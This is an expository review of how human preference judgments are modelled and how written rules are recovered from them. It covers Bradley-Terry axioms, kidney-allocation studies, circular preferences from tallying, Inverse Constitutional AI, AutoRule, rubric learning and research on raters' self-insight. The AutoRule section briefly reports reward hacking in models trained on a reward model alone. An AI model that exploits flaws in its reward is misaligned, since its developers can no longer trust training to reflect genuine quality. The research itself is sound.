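**Complementarity** means that the order of presentation makes no difference, so H(x₁, x₂) = 1 − H(x₂, x₁). A rater who picks A over B 70% of the time when A is on the left also does so when A is on the right. If the options can be listed, this is enough to write H as g(h(x₁) − h(x₂)), where h gives every option a number and g converts differences into probabilities. This result is weaker than it looks, because a higher number needn't mean a better option. The proof numbers the options 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that every difference identifies a single pair, and g can then be a lookup table of the rater's choice probabilities.

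**Weak transitivity** requires the probability of choosing A over C to follow, by one fixed and continuous formula, from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. **Codomain span** is a technical condition. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be a second option against which the rater would choose the first with exactly that probability. Together with complementarity, these two axioms replace the lookup table with a smooth, rising σ:

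H(x₁, x₂) = σ( h(x₁) − h(x₂) )

A higher number now means a better chance of being chosen, and the gaps between numbers add. If a rater chooses A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, a logistic σ puts both gaps at 0.8. The gap between A and C is then 1.6, which implies that the rater chooses A over C 83% of the time. A σ based on the normal distribution gives 84%. To derive the logistic function in particular, we must also assume that, in choices among three or more options, adding an option doesn't change the relative chances of the others.

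**Noninteractive compositionality** is the condition that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone. It splits h(x) into a separate hᵢ for each feature, which completes the formula. If an extra dependent adds 0.5 points and an extra decade of life adds 0.3, both together add 0.8.

**Conditionally interactive compositionality** relaxes that requirement by exempting chosen context features. The rater can then have a different set of curves for each value of the context. For example, if the context is the number of dependents, life gained could matter only for patients who have none.

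Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory, and note that weak transitivity doesn't presuppose a single underlying utility. However, the first three axioms together imply one, since h gives each option a single score. They also exclude a perfectly consistent rater. If someone always chooses A over C and B over C, a fixed formula has to assign equal probabilities to A over B and B over A, even if the person always prefers A. The researchers acknowledge this conflict with certainty in their proof. It matters little in practice, because very large score gaps give probabilities close to certainty. Codomain span is also unrealistic, because it needs infinitely many options, and one of the kidney studies had only 81 possible patients. The axioms are a reason to try the formula, but the evidence that raters follow it has to come from their choices.

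### The kidney allocation tests

The real choices came from two earlier studies, in which most of the same researchers had tested whether moral preferences stay stable. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days and chose which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. The 15 people in Study One saw each patient's number of dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. Each feature had three levels. The 40 people in Study Two saw five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity. Removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks left Cousins and colleagues with about 383 choices per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

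They also simulated 1,000 choices from each of five deciders, DM1 to DM5, whose rules came from people's descriptions of how they would decide.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each decider, real or simulated:

1. Set aside 30% of the choices for testing.
2. Learn the points that each feature value earns by minimising the prediction loss on the other 70%. Each curve may only rise or only fall.
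3. For real participants, allow one context feature. Try each candidate in turn and keep the one that predicts best on a part of the training data held back for this purpose.
4. Measure accuracy on the test choices, and repeat everything 20 times with new random splits.

A small penalty in step 2 also kept the curves for different contexts from differing too much. One version of the model used the same logistic loss that reward models use. The table compares this version with some alternatives.

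| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network as the score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On real people, the two-stage model is not meaningfully better than logistic regression. The difference of 0.01 in Study Two is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.05 for both models. On the simulated deciders, the two-stage model does better by 0.04. Most of that advantage probably comes from allowing curves, because a generalised additive model, a standard method that also fits one curve per feature, reached 0.88. The model in the last row of the table, which is the closest to an ordinary reward model, did badly in two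 of the three columns, perhaps because a few hundred choices are too few to fit a flexible score.

### Simulated decider DM1

DM1 gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life. A patient also gets a point for having dependents and another for having waited more than six years. DM1 then subtracts patient B's points from patient A's, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and picks patient A if the result is above zero.

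Suppose patient A would gain ten years, has no dependents and has waited eight years, while patient B would gain five years, has two dependents and has waited three. A has two points and B has one. DM1 chooses A unless the noise is below −1, so the probability that it chooses A is 84%.

The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's choices, logistic regression 74% and a decision tree 68%. Because of the noise, even DM1's exact rule would predict only about 80% if half the patients had dependents, half had waited more than six years and no two gained equal years. The fitted curves also correctly jumped between no dependents and one, and rose after six years of waiting. A logistic regression has a single slope for each feature, so it can't show either change.

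DM1's point for life gained is different because it depends on how the two patients compare. Suppose three patients are identical except that they would gain 30, 20 and 10 years. In every pairing, DM1 chooses the patient who would gain more years 84% of the time, because a bigger gap earns no extra point. In the two-stage model gaps add up, so if it predicts 84% for each 10-year gap, it must predict about 97% for the 20-year gap. The model can recover DM1's thresholds but can only approximate this step.

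### Participant P4

P4 took part in Study One and was harder to predict than most. The fitted two-stage model suggests the following rule:

- Dependents and drinking matter most, and past crimes hardly matter.
- Having one dependent instead of none makes a big difference, but a second adds little.
- Life gained counts only for patients without dependents.
- In some of these contexts, life gained and drinking also work through thresholds.

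Its accuracy was 0.78. A logistic regression reached 0.76 but showed only which features mattered. A decision tree reached 0.70 but captured the jump at one dependent and the special role of life gained. Each split had roughly 115 test choices, so the 0.02 lead over logistic regression is about two choices.

### Whether the model follows the rater's steps

If accuracy barely differs, the claim of process fidelity needs other evidence. Equal accuracy isn't evidence against the model either, because the kidney data could hardly distinguish a curve from a line. A threshold that gives 0, 1 and 1 points for zero, one and two dependents differs from a line that gives 0, 0.5 and 1 only at the middle value. The predicted choice changes only when that half point changes which option scores higher. Ganzach cites Dawes and Corrigan's more general argument that a weighted sum predicts well even when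 the true rule is curved, provided each cue always pushes the judgment in one direction.

The simulated deciders provide the best evidence in the paper, because their steps are known. They show that the method can find a threshold when a decider uses one. But Cousins and colleagues built these deciders from the kinds of shortcut they had designed the model to represent, so the result is little evidence about whether real raters use those shortcuts.

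The evidence for P4 is weaker. The curves look like shortcuts that people have described in interviews, and the decision tree agrees on two details, although it used the same data. The paper does not report checking the curves against P4's own account. Cousins and colleagues say that the model's interpretability still needs testing with users. They also ask whether a model that excludes some human inconsistencies follows the process people use or an idealised version of it.

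A stronger test would use pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. For P4, such a pair might include one patient with two dependents and another with one dependent and slightly fewer drinks. Someone with a threshold at one dependent should decide by the number of drinks, while someone who counts dependents may well choose the patient with two.

AutoCog works on this principle. In one run, participants chose between products that several experts had rated on a numerical scale. The run ended with two theories, one in which people add up the ratings with diminishing returns and one in which they check only whether each rating passes a threshold. The theories fitted equally well, each with a mean squared error of 0.018 in predicting the share of participants who chose each product. The researchers preferred the first theory because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54%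 of the pairs, compared with 20% for diminishing returns.

Jagadish and colleagues then published their predictions in advance and recruited new participants. On pairs designed to separate diminishing returns from a plain weighted sum, people's choices matched diminishing returns 26 percentage points more often. The margin was 36 points over tallying and 27 over take-the-best. Other pairs, such as (1, 4, 2, 2) and (0, 5, 2, 2), set a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale against an equal one at the high end. People chose the low-end advantage 58% of the time, as diminishing returns would predict.

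This is much better evidence of how people decide than a high average accuracy, but the new study left out the threshold theory, the closest rival. Someone who counts any rating of 1 or more as satisfactory would also choose (1, 4, 2, 2), because the only unsatisfactory rating is the 0 in the other option. The study makes a plain weighted sum unlikely, but it doesn't establish which kind of curve people use.

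### Why tallying defeats a single score

In the two-stage model, editing comes before comparison. A rater who tallies works in the opposite order, comparing the options on each feature, keeping only which is better, and then counting. Take three options with three features, where higher is better:

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
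| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A on features 1 and 2, C beats B on features 1 and 3, and A beats C on features 2 and 3. A rater who chooses whichever option wins on more features will therefore prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, without making a mistake.

As with the earlier rater who chose sometimes by errors and sometimes by length, no set of scores can reproduce these choices, whatever the curves look like. All three gaps would have to be positive, but they always cancel:

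[h(B) − h(A)] + [h(C) − h(B)] + [h(A) − h(C)] = 0

Adding a context feature doesn't help, because each option still gets one score. Neither does a larger neural network that also gives each option one score. If the three pairs are equally common in the training data, the logistic loss is lowest when all the scores are equal. The fitted model then gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, although the rater has no doubt about any of the three choices.

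Weak transitivity is the axiom that fails. Suppose the options are instead (1, 1, 3), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1). The second beats the first by two features to one, and the third beats the second by the same margin, as before. But the third now beats the first too, so no fixed formula can derive the third result from the first two in both trios. Complementarity still holds, and its numbering trick still works. If A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 4, then in the lookup table the higher number wins when the difference is 1 or 2 and loses when it is 3. This reproduces the circle, but the numbers no longer measure how good an option is.

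The two-stage model beat the alternatives on four of the five simulated deciders. The exception was DM5, which uses pure tallying. Cousins and colleagues describe the comparison stage of their fitted model as tallying, but the model averages the edited scores, which keeps the size of each difference that a tally would discard.

A weighted sum can predict a tallying rater's choices with little loss of accuracy. With three features at three levels, a tally gives a winner for 270 pairs of options. An equally weighted sum picks the same winner in 258 of them and ties in the other 12, so it would be right about 98% of the time if coin tosses settled the ties. The circle above consists entirely of such ties. A researcher could see 98% predictive fit and wrongly conclude that the rater adds up the feature values.

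### How often people choose in circles

Pure tallying seems to describe most people poorly when cues are graded. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* compares several rules with the human choices from the ten experiments that led AutoCog to its diminishing-returns and threshold theories. The mean squared error was 0.161 for tallying and 0.110 for take-the-best, so the predicted shares were typically off by about 40 and 33 percentage points. The best rules, including diminishing returns, had errors of about 0.02. Another of these best rules, described by Jagadish and colleagues, combines shortcuts. The rater checks the cues in order of reliability, may stop at a large enough difference, and uses a weighted sum if no difference is large enough.

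Psychologists disagree about whether people really have circular preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to create situations in which individuals would consistently choose in circles. *Transitivity of preferences* re-examines those data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and finds many of them compatible with preferences that are never circular, because a person's ranking can change from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. None of these rankings is circular, but over many trials the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three.

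The cause makes no difference for a reward model, because a single score can't fit such data in either case. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log odds of the choices, ln(p / (1 − p)), sum to zero around every closed loop of options. Data can fail this test without any circle in the majority choices, as DM1's do for the patients who gain 30, 20 and 10 years, where the sum is 1.67 + 1.67 − 1.67 = 1.67. Xing applied the test to people's votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena and found loops with nonzero sums that sampling noise could not explain. Those votes pool many people, so they don't show that any one voter tallies. Xing's explanation is that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

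Some alignment researchers have responded by scoring pairs instead of single outputs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each output a list of numbers and combines two lists into a score that changes sign when the outputs are swapped. For example, A, B and C could sit at twelve, four and eight o'clock, with each beating the one a third of a turn behind it. The model can reproduce a tallier's circular preferences, but one can't tell from the positions that the rater was counting features.

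A method closer to the rater's steps is to regress the choices on only the sign of each feature difference (+1, 0 or −1). With equal weights this is tallying, and it gives the right winner for all three pairs in the circle. It also handles DM1's point for life gained, which the two-stage model could only approximate. But an output has no score of its own under such a rule, which is a drawback for training. A developer would first have to decide what to compare each output with, and in a circle that decision can determine which output wins.

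## Recovering rules in words from preferences between texts

The kidney studies described each patient by four or five features. Chatbot answers don't come with a list of features, and they can differ in thousands of ways. A researcher who writes a list by hand will find only rules that use the features on it.

An embedding, a long row of numbers that a language model computes from a text, removes the need for the hand-written list. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use 4,096 numbers for each option. A logistic regression could give every number a weight, but few raters make 4,096 choices, so many different sets of weights would fit one rater's choices equally well, and a reader couldn't interpret the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most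 people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because its name comes first alphabetically. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for which reasons are more likely.

Language models do learn that sense from their training text. Since 2024, researchers have used them to propose rules in plain words and have then checked those rules against raters' choices.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

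Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the direction of Anthropic's constitutional AI. They start from preferences and search for a short list of written principles, a "constitution", that lets a model reproduce them:

maximise agreement(p₀, p_M(c)) over constitutions c with at most n principles

p₀ denotes the raters' choices, and p_M(c) denotes the choices a language model M makes after reading the constitution c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which these choices match, so the objective measures predictive fit, not process fidelity.

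Nobody can try every possible constitution, so the method narrows the search in five steps:

1. Propose principles. A language model sees one pair of texts and the rater's choice, and writes several principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. Group the proposals by their embeddings, because the model will have written many near-duplicates.
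3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Test each principle. A language model applies it to every pair and records which text it favours, or that it isn't relevant. Comparing these verdicts with the raters' choices gives each principle a count of right and wrong verdicts.
5. Filter. Drop any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, rank the rest by right minus wrong verdicts, and keep the top few.

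A judge model, which is a language model with the finished constitution in its prompt, then labels the pairs.

The testing in step 4 is essential. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead, agreement on three datasets with known rules fell from 84–92% to 31–69%.

### Planted rules and human choices

Those three datasets had 30 pairs each, ten for each of three rules the researchers had planted. In one, the rules were arbitrary tastes for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. In another, the rules favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and in the last, those labels were reversed. The human choices came from AlpacaEval, where four people labelled each pair. The researchers took the majority choice, derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They also repeated this with every human label reversed.

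| Data | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Planted: truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| Planted: the same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices | 73% | 68% |
| Human choices, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The constitutions for the planted data were often worded much like the planted rules. This is good evidence that the method can find a simple rule when one exists, although the researchers tested these constitutions on the same 30 pairs they had used to find them.

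On real human choices the constitution slightly lowered agreement. The judge model, GPT-4o, already shared most of the raters' preferences, so a constitution could make those preferences readable but could do little to improve predictions. On the reversed labels the constitution greatly raised agreement, to 66%, but swapping every label that GPT-4o gives without a constitution does better, at 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its usual preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, part of the 66% comes from this reversal and not from applying the principles.

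They also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, who had made 12 and 9 choices. Each user's own constitution predicted their choices more accurately than the other user's did, with 93% accuracy against 83% for one user and 94% against 80% for the other. With so few choices, each gap amounts to a little over one choice, and the researchers again tested the constitutions on the same choices they had fitted them to.

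*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that an improved version of the algorithm did better than the original in every setting tried, but the main difficulties remained. Datasets with subtle differences between the answers were still hard, and giving a model the constitution as instructions did not clearly improve its answers.

### AutoRule and its effect on trained models

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) uses recovered rules as a training reward. It extracts them with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The model is given a pair of answers, told which one was preferred, and asked to justify the choice. It then extracts rules from each chain of reasoning separately and merges duplicates across all the chains, which leaves 1–2% of the original number of rules. One remaining rule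 is "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation."

During training, a smaller language model checks each new answer against each of the K rules and gives a 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and a 0 if not. The rule reward is the share of rules satisfied:

r_rules = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Wang and Xiong rescale this to 10 × r_rules − 7.5, add the score from an ordinary reward model, and subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With 20 rules, an answer that satisfies 16 gets 0.5 from the rules and one that satisfies 18 gets 1.5. Every rule counts equally, as in tallying, but the count can't produce circular preferences because it is made for each answer separately rather than by comparing two answers.

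They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with and without the rule reward. Other language models judged the results on the UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench tests.

| Training reward | UltraFeedback: wins against the starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0: wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 75.9% | 15.1% | 7.68 |
| Reward model, settings tuned to limit length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 7.40 |
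| Reward model with a length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 7.29 |
| Reward model plus AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 7.85 |

The gain on AlpacaEval is substantial, but the extracted rules don't account for all of it. Wang and Xiong also told the checking model to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise. They tested two versions that between them removed this instruction and the rescaling. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.5% in one and 16.5% in the other, no better than the 16.8% achieved without any rules. The researchers added the conciseness instruction themselves, although some of the extracted rules also call for brevity.

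The rules may also reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. In longer training runs, models trained on the reward model alone or with a length penalty began to get worse on UltraFeedback, while the AutoRule model and a model with settings tuned to limit length held steady. On AlpacaEval, the AutoRule model stayed about five points ahead of the tuned model, though each measurement used only 128 questions.

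Better answers don't show that anyone followed the rules when choosing between texts. The main experiment had no human rule to recover, because UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4's scores. The MT-Bench rules did come from human judgments, and on average they matched their labels more often than the UltraFeedback rules matched theirs.

### Finding the features before naming them

In both methods the model that proposes a rule knows which answer won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, withhold that information until the end:

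1. Subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other, to represent how the two differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features, here about four out of a possible 32.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask for a short description of it, such as "uses emojis".
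4. Have another language model apply the description to 300 other pairs. Keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate significantly with its measured strength.
5. Regress the raters' choices on each feature, controlling for length:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice. Only step 5 uses the choices, so the language model cannot tailor a reason to them. It can still misdescribe a feature, which step 4 is meant to catch.

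Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. They measured prediction by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.67 and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.77, so a handful of nameable features gave roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the features, finding all of them clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

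The method also found more predictive features than the older Inverse Constitutional AI. Across the top ten features on each of five datasets, 43 of its 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. One feature that Inverse Constitutional AI did not find was the tendency of Chatbot Arena users to vote against refusals, often in favour of harmful content. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

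### Rubrics learned from preferences

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, turn preferences into rubrics and check each rubric as they write it. A language model proposes criteria for one pair, and a judge model uses them to pick an answer. If the judge doesn't pick the preferred answer, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. A selection step then removes near-copies by keeping the criteria whose embeddings are most spread out. On one human-labelled dataset, new criteria stopped adding anything after 70 pairs, and the final set had about 60 criteria under five headings.

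With these rubrics, the judge model Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are highly compressible. But the judge model had already learned a great deal about good answers before it was given any rubric, so its accuracy doesn't come from the 70 pairs alone.

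A second result supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% over four tests with rubrics learned from human choices and 84.4% with rubrics learned from GPT-4's scores. Xie and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but if it hardly matters whether the labels came from people or from GPT-4, the rubrics probably contain a general idea of a good answer and little that is particular to the human raters.

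Several successors check their rubrics against the labels in a similar way. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a rubric only if it leads to the same choices as the human labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images, using five candidate rubrics for each pair and checking that each supports the original preference. *CDRRM* (2026) criticises earlier rubrics as too coarse and repetitive, and builds new ones by contrasting the chosen and rejected answers. However, *C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. *C2* addresses this by training on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones.

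### Reasons that no rater used

A language model that knows which answer won can nearly always give a plausible reason for the choice. Even if a contractor chose at random, the model would propose that the chosen answer was clearer or better organised, and ten rounds of revision would probably produce a rubric that passes the check. The rule would then come from the model, and the contractor's label would only determine which answer the model justified.

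Testing across many pairs removes most reasons that fit only one choice, but a rule can pass that test without anyone having used it. The researchers reversed the AlpacaEval labels to create a set of choices that nobody had made, and Inverse Constitutional AI still produced constitutions that reproduced 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 68% of the real ones. Findeis and colleagues say that their principles correlate with the raters' choices and that they cannot tell whether the raters used them.

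A correlated feature can even score higher than the true rule. Suppose Ana compares 100 pairs of answers and always chooses the one with fewer factual errors. In 80 of the pairs, that answer is also the longer one. A language model proposes two principles, "prefer the answer with fewer errors" and "prefer the longer answer", and a judge model tests both. The judge can always identify the longer answer, but it detects a difference in errors in only 50 pairs and gets 5 of those wrong.

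| Principle | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the longer answer | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Select the answer with fewer errors | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 |

Inverse Constitutional AI would rank length first. If the constitution could hold only one principle, it would be "select the longer answer", which would reproduce 80% of Ana's choices. Her real rule would reproduce only about 70%, even if the judge model guessed on the 50 pairs where it saw no difference. The ranking favours rules that the judge model can apply easily, whether or not the rater used them. A system trained on this constitution would write longer answers but make no fewer mistakes.

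A rule recovered from real data may fit raters' choices without being the rule they followed. In three of six runs on the AlpacaEval choices, the constitution included a principle that favoured wordy or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that any rater consciously followed it. Movva and colleagues found that answers stressing environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win in a dataset called Community Alignment. Three-quarters of its raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The raters were probably rejecting irrelevance, but a rule that penalises any mention of sustainability would fit their choices well.

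### Which checks help

Planting a known rule tests whether a method can recover it. The tests so far have been easy, with consistent choices and no rival cue deliberately added to mislead the method. A harder test would plant Ana's rule along with its correlation with length. Another would use random labels, for which a reliable method should return no rule.

Testing a rule on new choices by the same raters shows whether it fit the earlier choices only by luck. The test won't catch a rule that uses length when the raters judge by accuracy, because in new pairs from the same source the more accurate answer will still be longer about 80% of the time. As with P4, the researcher needs pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. The length rule is wrong on all 20 pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter, and a researcher could write more pairs like them.

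Testing a rule on held-out raters can show whether it is specific to one person or group, provided the choice of data doesn't predetermine the result. Findeis and colleagues tried to explain why one regional group of raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 models, unusually liked Mistral-7b's answers. The group's constitutions favoured concise answers and reproduced 77% of its choices, but only 38% of another group's. However, the researchers had selected 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral-7b's answer, so any trait typical of that model would predict those choices, whether or not the raters cared about it.

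Rival rule sets often predict equally well, an example of a general limit on inferring rules from choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that even a fixed list of principles doesn't determine the rule, because the list doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. They tried several ways of combining the same principles, across three datasets and six language models. These included a majority vote of the principles, which is tallying, and following the most accurate principle that applies, which is close to take-the-best.

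| How the principles combine | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |

The refined principles come from ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. With the original list, the judge model and the majority vote gave the same label only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that part of the judge model's accuracy comes from its own preferences, which the principles don't state. After refinement, the judge model is barely more accurate than the majority vote, and the two agree 78% of the time. But their accuracies are then too close to show much about how a rater weighs one principle against another.

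The wording of a principle doesn't fully determine how a model applies it either. When two language models both classified a principle as relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Anyone who reports a recovered constitution should therefore also report which model applied it and how.

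Raters' explanations provide evidence beyond their choices. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations in their method. In 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features on which the answers differed, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from those on which the answers did not differ. Part of that gap is expected, because people naturally explain a choice by pointing to a difference between the options. A stricter test would compare how often explanations match the features that predict choices with how often they match other features on which the same answers differ.

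Wojtowicz and colleagues ask people directly. Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing either option in a pair, and condenses these into a few named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, the participant sees what the model would infer from it and can confirm, remove or change the inference. The final weights θ minimise

Bradley-Terry loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

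where θ̄ holds the weights implied by the participant's corrections. The constant λ pulls the weights towards zero, and μ pulls them towards what the participant endorsed.

In two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random dimensions did. Participants' corrections could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. Asking for corrections is the most direct of the checks, because participants can reject a plausible reason that played no part in their choice. It has not yet been tested on chatbot answers, a harder case in which the named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Participants could also correct only the reasons they were shown, so any reason the model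 had not generated would stay missing.

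## What raters say about their own rules

Raters who describe their own rules can name a cue that no researcher or language model has thought of, and asking them is much quicker than collecting hundreds of judgments. Some companies already ask. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors, for example, justify their choices in writing. But people may not know how they decide, or may know and describe it badly. Psychologists call accurate knowledge of one's own decision rule self-insight, and usually measure it by comparing a person's stated rule with a model fitted to their judgments.

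### Ways of asking

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one mattered. The answers are already numbers, so no researcher has to interpret them. Judges were rarely confident when they talked about how important the cues were, and some thought their method too complicated to explain. The judges said they were satisfied with the points procedure, even those who believed they combined the cues in a complex way.

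Points can only describe a weighted sum, however. A rater who picks the answer with fewer errors, and looks at length only when the error counts are equal, might give errors 90 points and length 10, but the points wouldn't show that length is only a tiebreaker.

*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a thesis on family doctors, lists several ways researchers have asked people about their own rules. People have rated each cue on a scale, divided a pie chart among the cues, compared cues two at a time, or estimated in how many of 50 judgments a cue made a difference. Raters can also describe the rule in their own words. This lets them include thresholds and exceptions, but the researcher then has to turn the description into something that makes predictions. Another method is to show raters several fitted policies, one of them their own, and ask them to identify theirs.

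Raters can also think aloud while they judge. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that this can reveal what people are attending to before they forget it, but little about quick, automatic judgments. Harries adds that people who think aloud talk about the case in front of them, while a rule has to cover many. In one study of prescribing, the transcripts ranged from a single sentence to three pages.

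### Psychologist D

Hoffman tried to model one psychologist's ratings of sociability with products of cues. His paper calls this rater Psychologist D, one of five whom a colleague had interviewed at length. D saw each person's scores on eight scales of a personality questionnaire and rated their sociability from 1 to 9. For a high rating, D expected at least two of the scores for exhibition, dominance and heterosexuality to be at least one standard deviation above average, and the score for abasement to be average or low. D used the other four scales in pairs. For instance, the scores for change and affiliation made no difference unless both were very high or very low.

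Hoffman turned this description into a formula with four single scales and a product for each of the two pairs. Even with weights chosen by regression, the formula fitted D's ratings slightly worse than the plain weighted sum did, explaining 77% of the variation instead of 83% (correlations of 0.88 and 0.91).

D also divided points among the six parts. The stated weights clearly differed from the fitted ones, and D had overstated the importance of both products. Hoffman concluded that a computer would reproduce D's ratings better than D could by applying the stated weights. He suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but admitted that this was a reckless generalisation from one person.

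Hoffman's formula may have done worse partly because it mistranslated D's description. D described a count, in which two or three high scores out of three were enough, and the formula contains no such count. The comparison therefore shows only that one reading of D's description predicts slightly worse than a weighted sum, not that D's account was false. Judges with simple rules can misdescribe themselves too, as Judge 15 did despite judging almost exactly like a weighted sum.

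### The family doctors

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against self-insight. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. People explained their choices by describing differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with ready-made theories about what would plausibly cause it. If so, a rater's explanation is little more reliable than a guess by someone who watched the rater choose.

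Harries tested self-insight with doctors making a familiar decision. The doctors read descriptions of invented patients, each with 13 cues, and said how likely they would be to prescribe a drug, from 0 to 100. Each doctor then rated how much each cue had affected these decisions. Harries fitted a regression to each doctor's answers and compared its weights with the ratings.

| Treatment | Doctors | Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | Variation explained by fitted weights | Variation explained by stated weights |
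|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 33 | 0.66 | 42% | 21% |
| Drugs to prevent migraine | 34 | 0.69 | 64% | 36% |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 12 | 0.67 | 47% | 27% |

The doctors knew something about their own rules, but their stated weights explained at best a little over half as much of their decisions as the fitted weights did. The comparison favours the fitted weights because the regression fitted them to these same decisions. However, Harries cites earlier studies in which fitted weights also predicted decisions on new cases better than stated weights did.

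A doctor's statement that a cue didn't matter was more trustworthy than a statement that it did. Cues that a doctor rated low nearly always had little effect on the decisions, while cues rated high sometimes had a large effect and sometimes almost none. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 30 of the 33 doctors said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant effect in that direction for only seven. All 33 said the same of the patient's cholesterol level, and it had such an effect for 31.

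Other studies in Harries's review also found that people claimed to use more cues than they did. In one, 98% of participants said they had used all four cues, but according to the fitted models only 26% had. In another, the weights stated by 49 of the 89 doctors predicted their judgments less well than equal weights did.

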